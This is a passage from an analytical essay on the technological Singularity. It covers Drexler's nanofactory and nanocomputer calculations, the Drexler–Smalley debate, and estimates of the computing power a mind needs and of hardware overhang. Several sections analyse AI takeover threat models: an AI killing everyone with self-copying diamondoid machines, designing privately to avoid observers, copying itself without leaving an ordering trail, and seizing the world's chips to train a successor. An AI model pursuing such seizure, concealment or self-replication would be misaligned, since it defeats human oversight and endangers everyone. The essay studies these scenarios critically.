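*Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992) also contains designs for computers that calculate with sliding rods about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide. According to Drexler, such a machine could perform 10^16 instructions per second for each watt of power. Yudkowsky's imagined megawatt of nanocomputers would then perform 10^22 instructions per second. The most compact version would perform 10^21 instructions per second and, at the same efficiency, give off 100 kilowatts of heat, about as much as fifty electric kettles. Drexler calculated that a cooling system could remove that much heat from a single cubic centimetre.

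Some of these figures come close to a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat (Freitas 1999, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*). Drexler's logic gates would release less than 10^-21 joules each time they switch. This is possible only because a carefully designed gate can switch without erasing anything. Phoenix estimated that a two-watt nanocomputer could match the fastest supercomputer of 2003, which drew 13 megawatts. Ordinary chips have improved greatly since then, so the advantage would be smaller today.

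### From one gram to a thousand tonnes

If a one-gram factory copies itself every hour and each copy starts work immediately, the factories' total mass reaches about a kilogram after ten hours, a tonne after twenty and 1,000 tonnes after thirty. Thirty doublings multiply the starting mass by slightly more than a billion. If copying takes a week, the same growth takes thirty weeks.

Even in theory, the copying time is far from certain. Drexler's worked example gives about one hour, but the summary of *Nanosystems* gives only an upper limit of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, for production systems to double. *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) assumes a 10-kilogram household machine that makes a kilogram of goods per hour. That machine would need ten hours to make its own mass, so thirty doublings would take twelve and a half days.

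These figures also hold only if supplies are unlimited. In the last of the thirty doublings, the factories must make 500 tonnes of new machinery, which requires more than 500 tonnes of carbon-rich feedstock and a great deal of energy. The table gives the power needed for that final doubling, calculated from published estimates of the energy needed per kilogram.

| Process | Energy per kilogram | Power if copying takes an hour | Power if copying takes a week |
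|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's best case, in which nearly every step is reversible | 0.1 million joules | 14 megawatts | 83 kilowatts |
| The bacterium *E. coli*, growing on sugar | 48 million joules | 6.7 gigawatts | 40 megawatts |
| Drexler's estimate for methods that make no effort to save energy | 100 million joules | 14 gigawatts | 83 megawatts |
| Phoenix's factory | 500 million joules | 69 gigawatts | 410 megawatts |

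A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, so factories that copied themselves every hour would soon need more power than any ordinary electricity supply could provide, unless they wasted nearly as little energy as in Drexler's best case. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on several of the designs, told Freitas that essentially all current proposals waste much more energy than that.

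Suppose the owner can draw only 10 megawatts, roughly the consumption of a small town, and making each kilogram takes 100 million joules. The factories can then make at most 360 kilograms per hour. Their mass doubles every hour for about eighteen hours, until they reach that limit. After that, it grows by 360 kilograms per hour. Reaching 1,000 tonnes takes nearly four months instead of thirty hours.

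Feedstock can supply some of the energy. Combining hydrocarbons with oxygen to make diamond-like parts releases energy, as burning does, and Drexler calculated a surplus of about 12 million joules per kilogram. But Freitas estimates that joining the parts into large products would probably use about 13 million, which cancels the surplus. The factory would also depend on a gas pipeline, so whoever controlled the pipeline could stop the growth.

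Almost all the energy ends up as heat. Phoenix's tabletop factory would give off about 200 kilowatts while making four kilograms in three hours, and would need nearly two litres of icy coolant every second. Freitas estimated that the planet could tolerate the heat of only about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person, so 1,000 tonnes would reach the limit for 100,000 people.

Heat matters most in the scenario where machines escape and eat the biosphere. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated that, without any obstacles, a single machine that copied itself in 100 seconds could consume all life in little over two hours. But Drexler's designs contain far more sulphur than living things, so gathering it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Machines that worked slowly enough to add only about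 4°C to global warming would need about twenty months to consume the biosphere, and faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect.

McCluskey replied that the machines could kill living things by cutting them into pieces and do most of the heat-producing chemistry later. Freitas's limit of twenty months therefore applies to converting the biosphere into machines, and is less reassuring about how quickly such machines could destroy it.

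### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, was the best-known critic of these designs. He credited *Engines of Creation* with drawing him into nanotechnology. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

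Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler would guide reactions without them, as enzymes do and as ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells, do. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes this letter and three others the two men exchanged.

Smalley accepted the comparison. He agreed that an assembler with enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water and so cannot build anything that water would destroy. He added that living things make no steel, copper or silicon crystals. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley asked what it was, since chemists had not found it in centuries of work. Smalley overstated his case, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents, but Drexler had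 yet to supply the chemistry he asked for.

Drexler answered that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together in a controlled environment, and accurate positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or make something else. He predicted millions of reliable reactions per second at each device.

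In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but seldom the one wanted. He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and that a robot arm moving in a few directions cannot guide them along it. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably, and he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work.

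Drexler had the better of the argument about fingers, and Smalley largely stopped defending his side of it. Only laboratory work can show how long Smalley's list of workable reactions is. Drexler needs enough reactions to build every part of a factory, not every possible substance, and a short list might be enough if it included reactions that make diamond. Smalley offered no proof that the list was too short, so his conclusion that assemblers were impossible went further than his evidence.

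None of the specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible. In practice, however, Smalley's side won. According to Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, the US government's new nanotechnology programme spent almost all its money on nanoscale chemistry, and the research programme Drexler proposed in 2007 received no funding.

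### Moving atoms in the laboratory

Experimenters had begun moving single atoms before *Nanosystems* appeared. In 1990 Don Eigler's group at IBM used the extremely sharp tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials on a nickel surface at four degrees above absolute zero. The atoms were only resting on the metal, whereas building a solid object requires strong chemical bonds.

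Rintamaki gives more weight to an experiment that a Japanese group published in 2003. The group used an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between its tip and a surface, to remove single silicon atoms from a silicon crystal and put others in. They worked at 78 degrees above absolute zero in a near-perfect vacuum and broke and formed the bonds by mechanical force alone, which is mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense. The experiment refutes the claim that machines can never do chemistry this way. But the silicon crystal has a very regular surface, and replacing an atom in a flat layer is much easier than building upwards.

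Experimental progress after that was slow. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a theoretical design for a set of tools that should be able to build diamond, but no one has publicly reported testing it directly. Later experimenters obtained sharper images by attaching a carbon monoxide molecule to the microscope's tip, and in 2016 a group made a rewritable one-kilobyte memory by rearranging single atoms on a surface. Theoretical papers in 2021 and 2023 proposed ways to stack atoms vertically.

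Rintamaki divided the work into stages: mechanosynthesis of any kind, then a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and finally an object large enough to see. As of 2024, only mechanosynthesis had clearly been achieved. He thought the mathematics of *Nanosystems* worked well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turned out slower and weaker than Drexler claimed. But he found Drexler's 4-million-atom arm poorly understood and expected the first assembler to be something smaller.

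Even a microscope that worked perfectly, placing one atom per second, would need 46 days to build one of Drexler's arms and about 1.6 million billion years to place the atoms in a gram of diamond. The engineer Mark Friedenbach pointed out in a note on Rintamaki's review that the microscope is slow largely because of its size. The crystals that move its tip are visible to the naked eye, and a nanoscale arm would not have that problem. The first useful arm might therefore take months of painstaking work, but progress could be much faster after that.

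Reliability matters at least as much as speed. Drexler's smallest self-contained assembler would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and Freitas and Merkle put its tolerable error rate at one in 100 million operations. At that rate, if each atom took one operation, about four in five copies would have no errors. At one error in a million operations, each copy would have about 20. One error in 100 million is a demanding standard for a process that experimenters still carry out one atom at a time.

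### What calculation can establish

Calculations can show that a machine breaks no known law of physics and estimate how well it would perform if built. The US National Academy of Sciences examined Drexler's work at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the academy's committee identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations, but judged that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency such systems would eventually reach. The committee recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature.

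Drexler compared his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and calculations of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. The comparison is fair to him, since both sets of calculations were right, but no one could have predicted from the physics alone how long each technology would take. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic mathematics of space rockets in 1903, and the first satellite flew 54 years later. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States used a bomb less than seven years later.

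Calculations are even less useful for estimating how long a superintelligence would need to develop molecular manufacturing. That depends largely on how many rounds of experiments it would have to run, and nobody has a theory for calculating that number.

### The dispute over "diamondoid bacteria"

That unknown number was central to the dispute over Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI kills everyone with self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous titotal, reviewed the research and found a small field with much theory, few experiments and little recent progress. Titotal doubted that an AI could skip the long experimental programme that human researchers would need.

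Defenders of the scenario argue that bacteria show tiny self-copying machines can exist. Weak forces hold the folded proteins in bacteria together, so machines held together throughout by strong bonds should be able to outperform them, as aircraft outperform birds. This is a good argument that better machines are possible, but it leaves open how to build the first ones starting from present-day laboratories.

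The most detailed objection in the discussion came from someone whose company is trying to build Drexler's machines. Chemists usually simulate materials with density functional theory, an approximate method. The computing it needs grows with roughly the cube of the system's size, so doubling the size takes about eight times as much. Its common forms poorly model the weak attraction between neighbouring surfaces, which strongly affects tiny moving parts. The participant said that simulations of diamond-building reactions that used little computing had given precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. The laboratory results are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but someone trying to build the machines has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

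A defender proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers have perfect memories and a billion years to think, but only 10^30 FLOP of computing and almost no new experiments. He gave them about a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology, and a superintelligence might be more capable still. His opponent gave them no chance, comparing the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, where extra thinking time does not help.

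The comparison with hidden fingers goes too far, because chemistry follows known laws and a reasoner can predict much of it, but the underlying objection is sound. Many published results are wrong, and many different models would fit the existing data. The thinkers could list the possibilities and still not know which one describes the real surface. A few well-chosen measurements might settle the matter, so the ban on experiments greatly affects the answer. A real superintelligence could pay laboratories to make measurements, though the same participant warned that no laboratory was equipped for the relevant work without years of preparation.

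The defender also argued that the danger would not depend on nanotechnology, because weaker AI systems would make human workers obsolete before any AI was powerful enough to design such machines. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to prefer a definition of the Singularity based on AI alone. If general AI has already taken over most work and most decisions when molecular factories arrive, the factories mark a later stage of the upheaval, and people who wait for them before declaring a Singularity will declare it too late.

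### The route through biology

The alternative to pushing atoms around in a vacuum is to start with molecules that assemble themselves in water, as Drexler proposed in 1981. By 2003 he envisioned that engineers would use self-assembly to build simple molecular machines in solution, use those machines to gain some control over where reactions happen, and use that control to build better machines. Each generation would move further from biology, and the last would work with diamond-like materials.

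In a talk at a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) said an early machine would need a varied set of precisely made building blocks, a mechanism that chooses where each block binds, and low error rates. External signals would drive tiny stepping motors, much as they drive the motors of a 3D printer. A million billion such devices, each 100 nanometres across, would weigh about a gram, so even slow ones could make useful amounts of material. DNA nanotechnology already supplies some of the structural parts. In DNA origami, researchers design strands that fold themselves into chosen shapes.

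AI has made the protein part of this plan look much more realistic. Engineers now use it to design new proteins, and laboratory tests have confirmed that some of them bind to their intended targets.

Even a low success rate need not be discouraging if engineers can test each part separately. Suppose that 11% of designs work and a machine needs ten new parts. Testing parts separately, engineers should need about ninety tests to find ten that work, whereas if they could test only whole machines, about one design in four billion would have ten working parts. But binding is only one of the abilities that Drexler's early machine requires. The parts would also have to fit together, move on command, release what they hold and do so many thousands of times with few errors, and evidence that a protein binds its target doesn't show that it can do any of this.

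Bacteria already copy themselves, and the fastest divide every 15 to 20 minutes, so in theory a gram of them could become 1,000 tonnes within ten hours. In practice they run out of food and oxygen long before that, just as a nanofactory would run short of power and feedstock. Smalley's complaint about water also applies, since water-based machines could make proteins, drugs and perhaps wood-like materials but would struggle to make the hard, dry components in Drexler's computers.

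An AI with advanced biotechnology could therefore act on the physical world in alarming ways while still running on chips from ordinary factories. The version of the Singularity that requires efficient nanotechnology also needs the later, harder machines. Richard Jones, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy consulted, doubted that engineers could get from the soft machines to the hard ones at all. Drexler and Phoenix thought a well-funded, coordinated effort might produce transformative factories within a decade, while the other specialists expected it to take longer.

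All of them thought that someone who followed the field closely would be very unlikely to be taken by surprise, unless a government ran a secret project. They gave those answers about a decade ago and had human researchers in mind. An AI that did most of the design work privately could remove many of the papers, conferences and failed prototypes that such an observer would watch for, though it would still have to order the equipment.

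## Estimates of the computing power a mind needs

The cheap-computing version of the Singularity depends on the possibility that the computers needed to run more copies of an AI already exist. An AI whose only goal was to make more copies of itself might then not have to order anything, so it would not leave the trail that ordering laboratory equipment would.

The size of the jump depends on how much computing power the world has and how much one mind needs. Analysts know the world's total to within a factor of about two, but estimates of what a mind needs span roughly eight orders of magnitude.

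### Why a late arrival would be a sudden one

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff both argued from hardware trends that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. They expected computers as powerful as a brain to become cheap within a few decades, and programmers to write human-level software within about twenty years after that. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined what follows if the software takes much longer.

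Sandberg (2010) noted in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that a shortage of rare insights was holding progress back. Experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten.

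Suppose that a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s and that a large project can just afford a computer that powerful. If the software is ready, the project can run one copy of the mind and can add more only as fast as it can buy hardware. If the software takes another twenty years, and the computing power a given budget buys doubles every two years, the same project starts with about a thousand copies. After a forty-year delay, it starts with about a million.

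Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early Singularity would be gradual, at least at the start, and a late one would be very sharp. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth. Salamon (2011) pointed out that the owners could also use the surplus for speed, since software, unlike a brain, can move to faster hardware.

A society that has watched AI disappoint for decades will not prepare for a breakthrough, and the hardware overhang grows the longer the disappointment lasts. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law but asked who would want to. He preferred to speed up the scanning and copying of human brains, which might arrive while hardware was still scarce, but he conceded that neuroscience could get stuck as AI had.

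Developers create a modern neural network by training it, which means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, until the network does well on enormous amounts of data. Running the finished network, called inference, takes far less compute than training it. Modern AI therefore does not fit the argument's assumption that the first AI will cost about as much to run as its makers can afford.

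The largest training run that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, listed in 2026 was for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Spread over 100 days, that averages about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the finished model were a human-level mind that needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the machines that trained it could run about 58,000 copies as soon as training ended, or 580,000 if each copy needed only 10^14 FLOP/s.

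The pseudonymous devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, estimates that the hardware used to train a human-level AI built like today's language models could run millions of copies of it. At 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, hardware able to run a million copies would perform nearly 10^28 FLOP in a 100-day training run. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate training runs would reach 10^28 FLOP within two years of Grok 4. An early Singularity would therefore come with an overhang too, because the owners have to assemble the training hardware before there is a mind to copy. Shulman and Sandberg's point still applies afterwards, when adding copies requires new chips or better software.

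### Counting the copies

The term "hardware overhang" has drifted. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* still uses it for a surplus big enough to run many powerful AI systems at once. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post that recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time, notes that researchers also use it for the ability to scale up the largest training runs quickly, and some merely mean that hardware sufficient for one human-level AI exists. The AI Impacts sense is the one that yields a number of copies:

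copies = installed compute ÷ compute needed to run one mind

Epoch AI measures installed compute in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. One H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. It expected Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, in July 2026.

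| Compute needed per mind | Copies on all the world's AI chips | Copies at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 400 million | 22 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 40 million | 2.2 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 400,000 | 22,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 40,000 | 2,200 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 40 | 2 |

Every row above the last would mean a large workforce, but the rows describe very different events. Forty million extra researchers would outnumber all the scientists and engineers now doing research, while forty thousand would be the size of a large university.

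These figures are upper limits. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, H100-equivalents compare chips by the peak speeds in their specifications, which real programs seldom reach, and the totals include chips that customers have received but not yet switched on. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. But the stock is growing by 2.6 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the March figure had probably almost doubled by December.

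That growth rate makes Shulman and Sandberg's warning more pressing than it was in 2010. If the compute available to a project doubles every two years, a five-year delay in the software multiplies the overhang by a little under six. If the compute grows 2.6 times a year, the same delay multiplies the overhang by about 120. Nobody knows whether the growth will last that long, and it has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that new capacity now grows about 2.5 times a year, compared with roughly six times in 2023.

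Few of these chips are idle. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. But an overhang can exist without idle chips, because owners can switch a busy chip to a more profitable program within minutes. A human-level mind that cost a few dollars an hour to run would earn more than most of the programs the chips run now.

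### What a brain computes

The human brain is the only machine known to do the full range of human intellectual work, so most estimates start there. The most thorough is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* It estimates how much compute would be enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. It does not estimate the compute needed to simulate a brain in full biological detail, which could be vastly greater.

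One of his methods is to count the signals that cross synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and the average nerve cell fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Another method starts from a part of the nervous system that programs can already imitate, such as the retina, which processes images before they reach the brain. Carlsmith scaled up the compute these programs need to the size of the whole brain. His estimates ranged from about 10^12 to 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on the part and the program. This range overlaps heavily with the one from the signal count.

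Carlsmith also looked for an upper limit, using the heat released by erasing bits, which constrains brains as well as Drexler's computers. A brain running on roughly 20 watts cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Since an ordinary arithmetic operation erases more than one bit, the brain is unlikely to perform the equivalent of much more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He sketched another method, based on how fast the brain moves information between its parts, but did not derive an estimate from it.

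Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 was needed. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. Estimates based on counting signals across synapses assume that synapses do most of the brain's computing. If chemical processes inside each cell also matter a great deal, the true figure is higher.

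If a mind needs 10^15 operations per second, one H100, a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, has enough computing power for two minds. The electricity would be cheap too. Epoch AI gives the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. At two minds per H100-equivalent, that is about 800 watts per mind, roughly forty times what a brain uses but less than half what an electric kettle uses.

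Carlsmith's figure describes only what the hardware must be able to do. Programmers would still have to work out how to write the program, and their algorithm might be worse or better than the brain's.

### Memory and speed

Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by the brain's also leaves out memory, which the engineer Jacob Cannell regards as the main obstacle. In *Brain Efficiency*, he calculated that a high-end chip of 2021 had enough arithmetic to run a network the size of a brain at the brain's slow pace, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. About a thousand chips together could store the network and run a thousand copies of it at once. That is still about one copy per chip, but one chip alone could not run a copy.

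A thousand identical copies of a mind can share one stored set of parameters only while none of them changes it. Today's language models meet that condition because they do not normally change their parameters while they work, whereas people learn as they work by changing their synapses.

In a later post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell put the brain's storage at about 10 terabytes and a high-end chip's at 100 gigabytes, so a mind that learned for itself would occupy a hundred chips. On those figures, the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents could hold only about 200,000 separately learning minds, compared with 40 million copies of a fixed one. The number of minds therefore depends heavily on what the copies have to do. The smaller number is not a firm limit, since a large company might get by with a few hundred specialists copied many times.

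Memory is also improving faster than arithmetic. The arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6 times in a year, while Epoch AI finds that their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. Epoch AI's index of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

Speeding up one mind is harder than making copies. Nerve cells fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second, which suggests a possible millionfold gain. But power use rises in proportion to speed. Cannell estimates that hardware as efficient as the brain would draw about 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. A machine the size of a brain that gave off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

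Ten kilowatts is only about the power of five electric kettles, though, and a mind running a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Cannell's limit rules out the most extreme speeds but still allows alarming ones, although nobody has yet built the hardware to reach them.

### How far the brain is from the limits

Existing chips determine the size of the initial jump, and later progress depends on how much room for improvement remains, which Cannell described as slack. If the brain is six orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than a practical computer could be, hardware could improve a millionfold after AI had matched the brain. He estimated that this represented about two decades of progress at the usual rate, which an intelligence explosion might compress into a far shorter time. If the brain is already close to the practical limit, hardware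 that matches it will have little room left to improve, and takeoff will be slower.

Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. He noted that nerve cells pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre to be ready for the next signal.

In his reply, Cannell assumes that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules each. A machine a million times more efficient would have to perform each one with 10^-19 joules. But each operation resembles a multiplication in which tiny currents represent the numbers, and a current made of few charged particles is noisy. Cannell calculates that multiplying with about 8 bits of precision requires around 100,000 particles, which takes over 10^-15 joules even at very low voltage. A better device could therefore be about sixty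 times more efficient than the brain, far less than a million. His separate estimate of the energy needed for the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of what brains actually use.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits of precision. Relative noise falls only with the square root of the number of particles, so a device with 5 bits would need about a sixtieth as many. The measurements Cannell cites suggest that an average synapse has about 5 bits. He answers that the largest and most precise synapses dominate the total. That may be true, but the slack could still be a few orders of magnitude wider than his headline suggests.

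Commenters on Cannell's posts objected more broadly that efficiency per joule is the wrong thing to measure. Aircraft replaced pigeons even though they may well use more energy to carry a kilogram a mile. A mind that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs $20 an hour, less than many skilled workers earn. Some commenters also mentioned reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, as Drexler's logic gates do. Cannell thinks such machines would be too large and too sensitive to errors to be practical.

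The critics are right that cheap copies would matter, because a mind can be worth running even if it is inefficient. Cannell's argument is stronger for a takeoff that lasts days. An AI would have to use existing computers during that time, because new chips take months or years to produce and nanoscale computers would first require molecular factories, which nobody knows how to build.

He used this to put a limit on self-improvement. An AI that redesigned itself would have to train its successor. Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP and assumed that each further level of ability takes ten times more. When he wrote, in 2023, the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. If training a human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP, even a system that seized all of these chips would need about ten days to train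 a successor one level up.

Three years of chip production have loosened that limit. The world's AI chips in March 2026 could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP a day, enough for the first such step in seven hours and the next in under three days. If human level takes only 10^24 FLOP, the same three days would be enough for four steps. The scenario still requires one system to control all the chips and train on them as if they were one computer, and Cannell thought poor connections between sites might cut the useful compute by a factor of 10 to 100. But Colossus 2 alone has about twice the computing power he assumed for the whole world, and it would complete the first step in five or six days.

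### Slack in software

Better programs could get round all these limits by doing the same work with fewer operations. Chess is a rare case where this gain has been measured. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by the pseudonymous hippke, found that the modern program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Better algorithms gave the same improvement as about 100 times more computing power, or ten years of hardware progress.

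If someone had written Stockfish in 1994, millions of home computers could have played at Deep Blue's level, three years before Deep Blue did. This is a small example of a hardware overhang. The overhang might be much larger for general intelligence, which has not had the decades of study that programmers had given chess, a narrow game. Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI, lose more strength on slow machines than traditional ones do.

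Cannell expects better software to do little to reduce the computing power a mind needs. He compares AI to video games, where good programmers got nearly all the performance out of each new generation of hardware within a few years, and no programmer could make a game from the 2020s run on a 1970s Atari console. He also notes that evolution arrived at similar brain circuits in several separate lineages, which suggests that much better ones are hard to find. The evolutionary argument is weaker than his one about energy, because evolution had to build brains from cells, with little energy and a skull that had to fit through a birth canal, and those constraints don't apply to software.

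Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, guess that software efficiency will still have room to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude when AI can fully automate AI research, a wide range that reflects how little is known. If the lowest figure is right and all of the improvement reduces the compute needed to run a mind, the same chips could eventually run a million times as many minds.

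The prices of existing models are better evidence than either guess. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Hardware has improved far more slowly, so much of the fall must come from software and competition between suppliers. Cannell's prediction that software had little room to improve looks wrong, at least for running models. But many companies found these savings a few at a time, whereas a sudden jump from an overhang would require many savings at once.

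### A brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the jump is still ahead. In a 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*, he argued that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He thinks language models work differently and will not grow into superintelligence. Once someone finds the algorithm, he expects that turning an unimpressive program into a superintelligence will take very little further research, and that the program will need far less compute than today's largest models.

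The argument's main support is how little computation people need to learn. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in the thirty-two years it takes to raise and educate an expert. Training Grok 4 took five hundred times as much. A thousand H100s, which a university or a modest company can afford, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days. To learn in that time, a machine would also need experience at about two thousand times the normal rate, which is possible with text and simulations but not with people or physical objects.

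Memory limits also weaken this case. Cannell estimates that a brain makes about 10^14 memory accesses a second and a high-end chip about 10^12. If a brain-like program needed as many accesses as a brain, the thousand chips would take about three years instead of six days, and only a company with hundreds of thousands of chips could finish within a week. So the basement project in Byrnes's title depends on a brain-like algorithm needing far fewer memory accesses than a brain makes.

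Today's large models are evidence against his view of training but partly support his view of running. Better models have mostly come from more compute. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP for training GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a factor of almost 10,000 between two models released about four years apart. Companies had a strong incentive to look for a cheaper method, which could have saved them billions of dollars. Cannell's range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for human-level training has held up fairly well as a guide to when models would become broadly useful, and Grok 4 has passed the top of it. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that by 2026 AI could solve a mathematical problem that experts had failed to solve for eighty years.

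Running these models takes far less computing power. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. A model with a trillion active parameters that writes fifty tokens a second therefore needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Processing long documents and waiting on memory raise the actual requirement well above that. Still, systems that can do much skilled intellectual work already run on roughly the computing power that brain-based estimates predicted. Developers also run an enormous number of copies of each new generation from the day they release it.

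This makes the overhang less dramatic. Developers have used new hardware as it arrived, whereas Sandberg imagined it piling up for decades while software lagged. Developers also repeat the copying with each new model, which is somewhat better than the last. If general AI comes about in this way, the number of such minds will not jump from zero to forty million in a single day.

Byrnes's algorithm would break the pattern. Companies are filling data centres with chips to train and run language models, and those chips would be available to a new kind of program that needed far fewer of them. The more the industry spends on the present method, the larger the overhang of computing power that a better method could use. Satariano and colleagues report that the world is on course to have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as in 2026.

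Some people have drawn the opposite lesson and argued that AI companies should race ahead to prevent an overhang. If the smartest AIs always use a large share of the world's hardware, no breakthrough can suddenly allow thousands of them to run far faster than humans. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call this a bad argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that intelligence probably has thresholds. The evolution from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual, yet only humans went on to build cities. Racing also leads companies to buy more chips, so it increases the stock that it is supposed to use up.

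The computing power a mind needs would also determine who controls the copies. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At 10^18 FLOP/s per mind, OpenAI could have run about 3,400 minds, and a thief with a stolen copy and a hundred chips could not have run one at full speed. At 10^14, the same hundred chips could do enough arithmetic for 2,000 minds, and governments could no longer contain the technology by watching large data centres.

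## Growth equations for machines that improve machines

The supply of chips determines how many human-level minds could start work on the day someone learns to build one. What happens next depends on how much and how quickly those minds can improve their successors. Since the 1980s, several writers have expressed this feedback loop as an equation. Some of these equations have solutions that reach infinity on a definite date, and only these versions of the technological Singularity involve a mathematical singularity.

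### How a curve reaches infinity

Let A be the level of some technology, such as computing speed, and dA/dt the rate at which it rises. Most models use a power law:

dA/dt = kA^r

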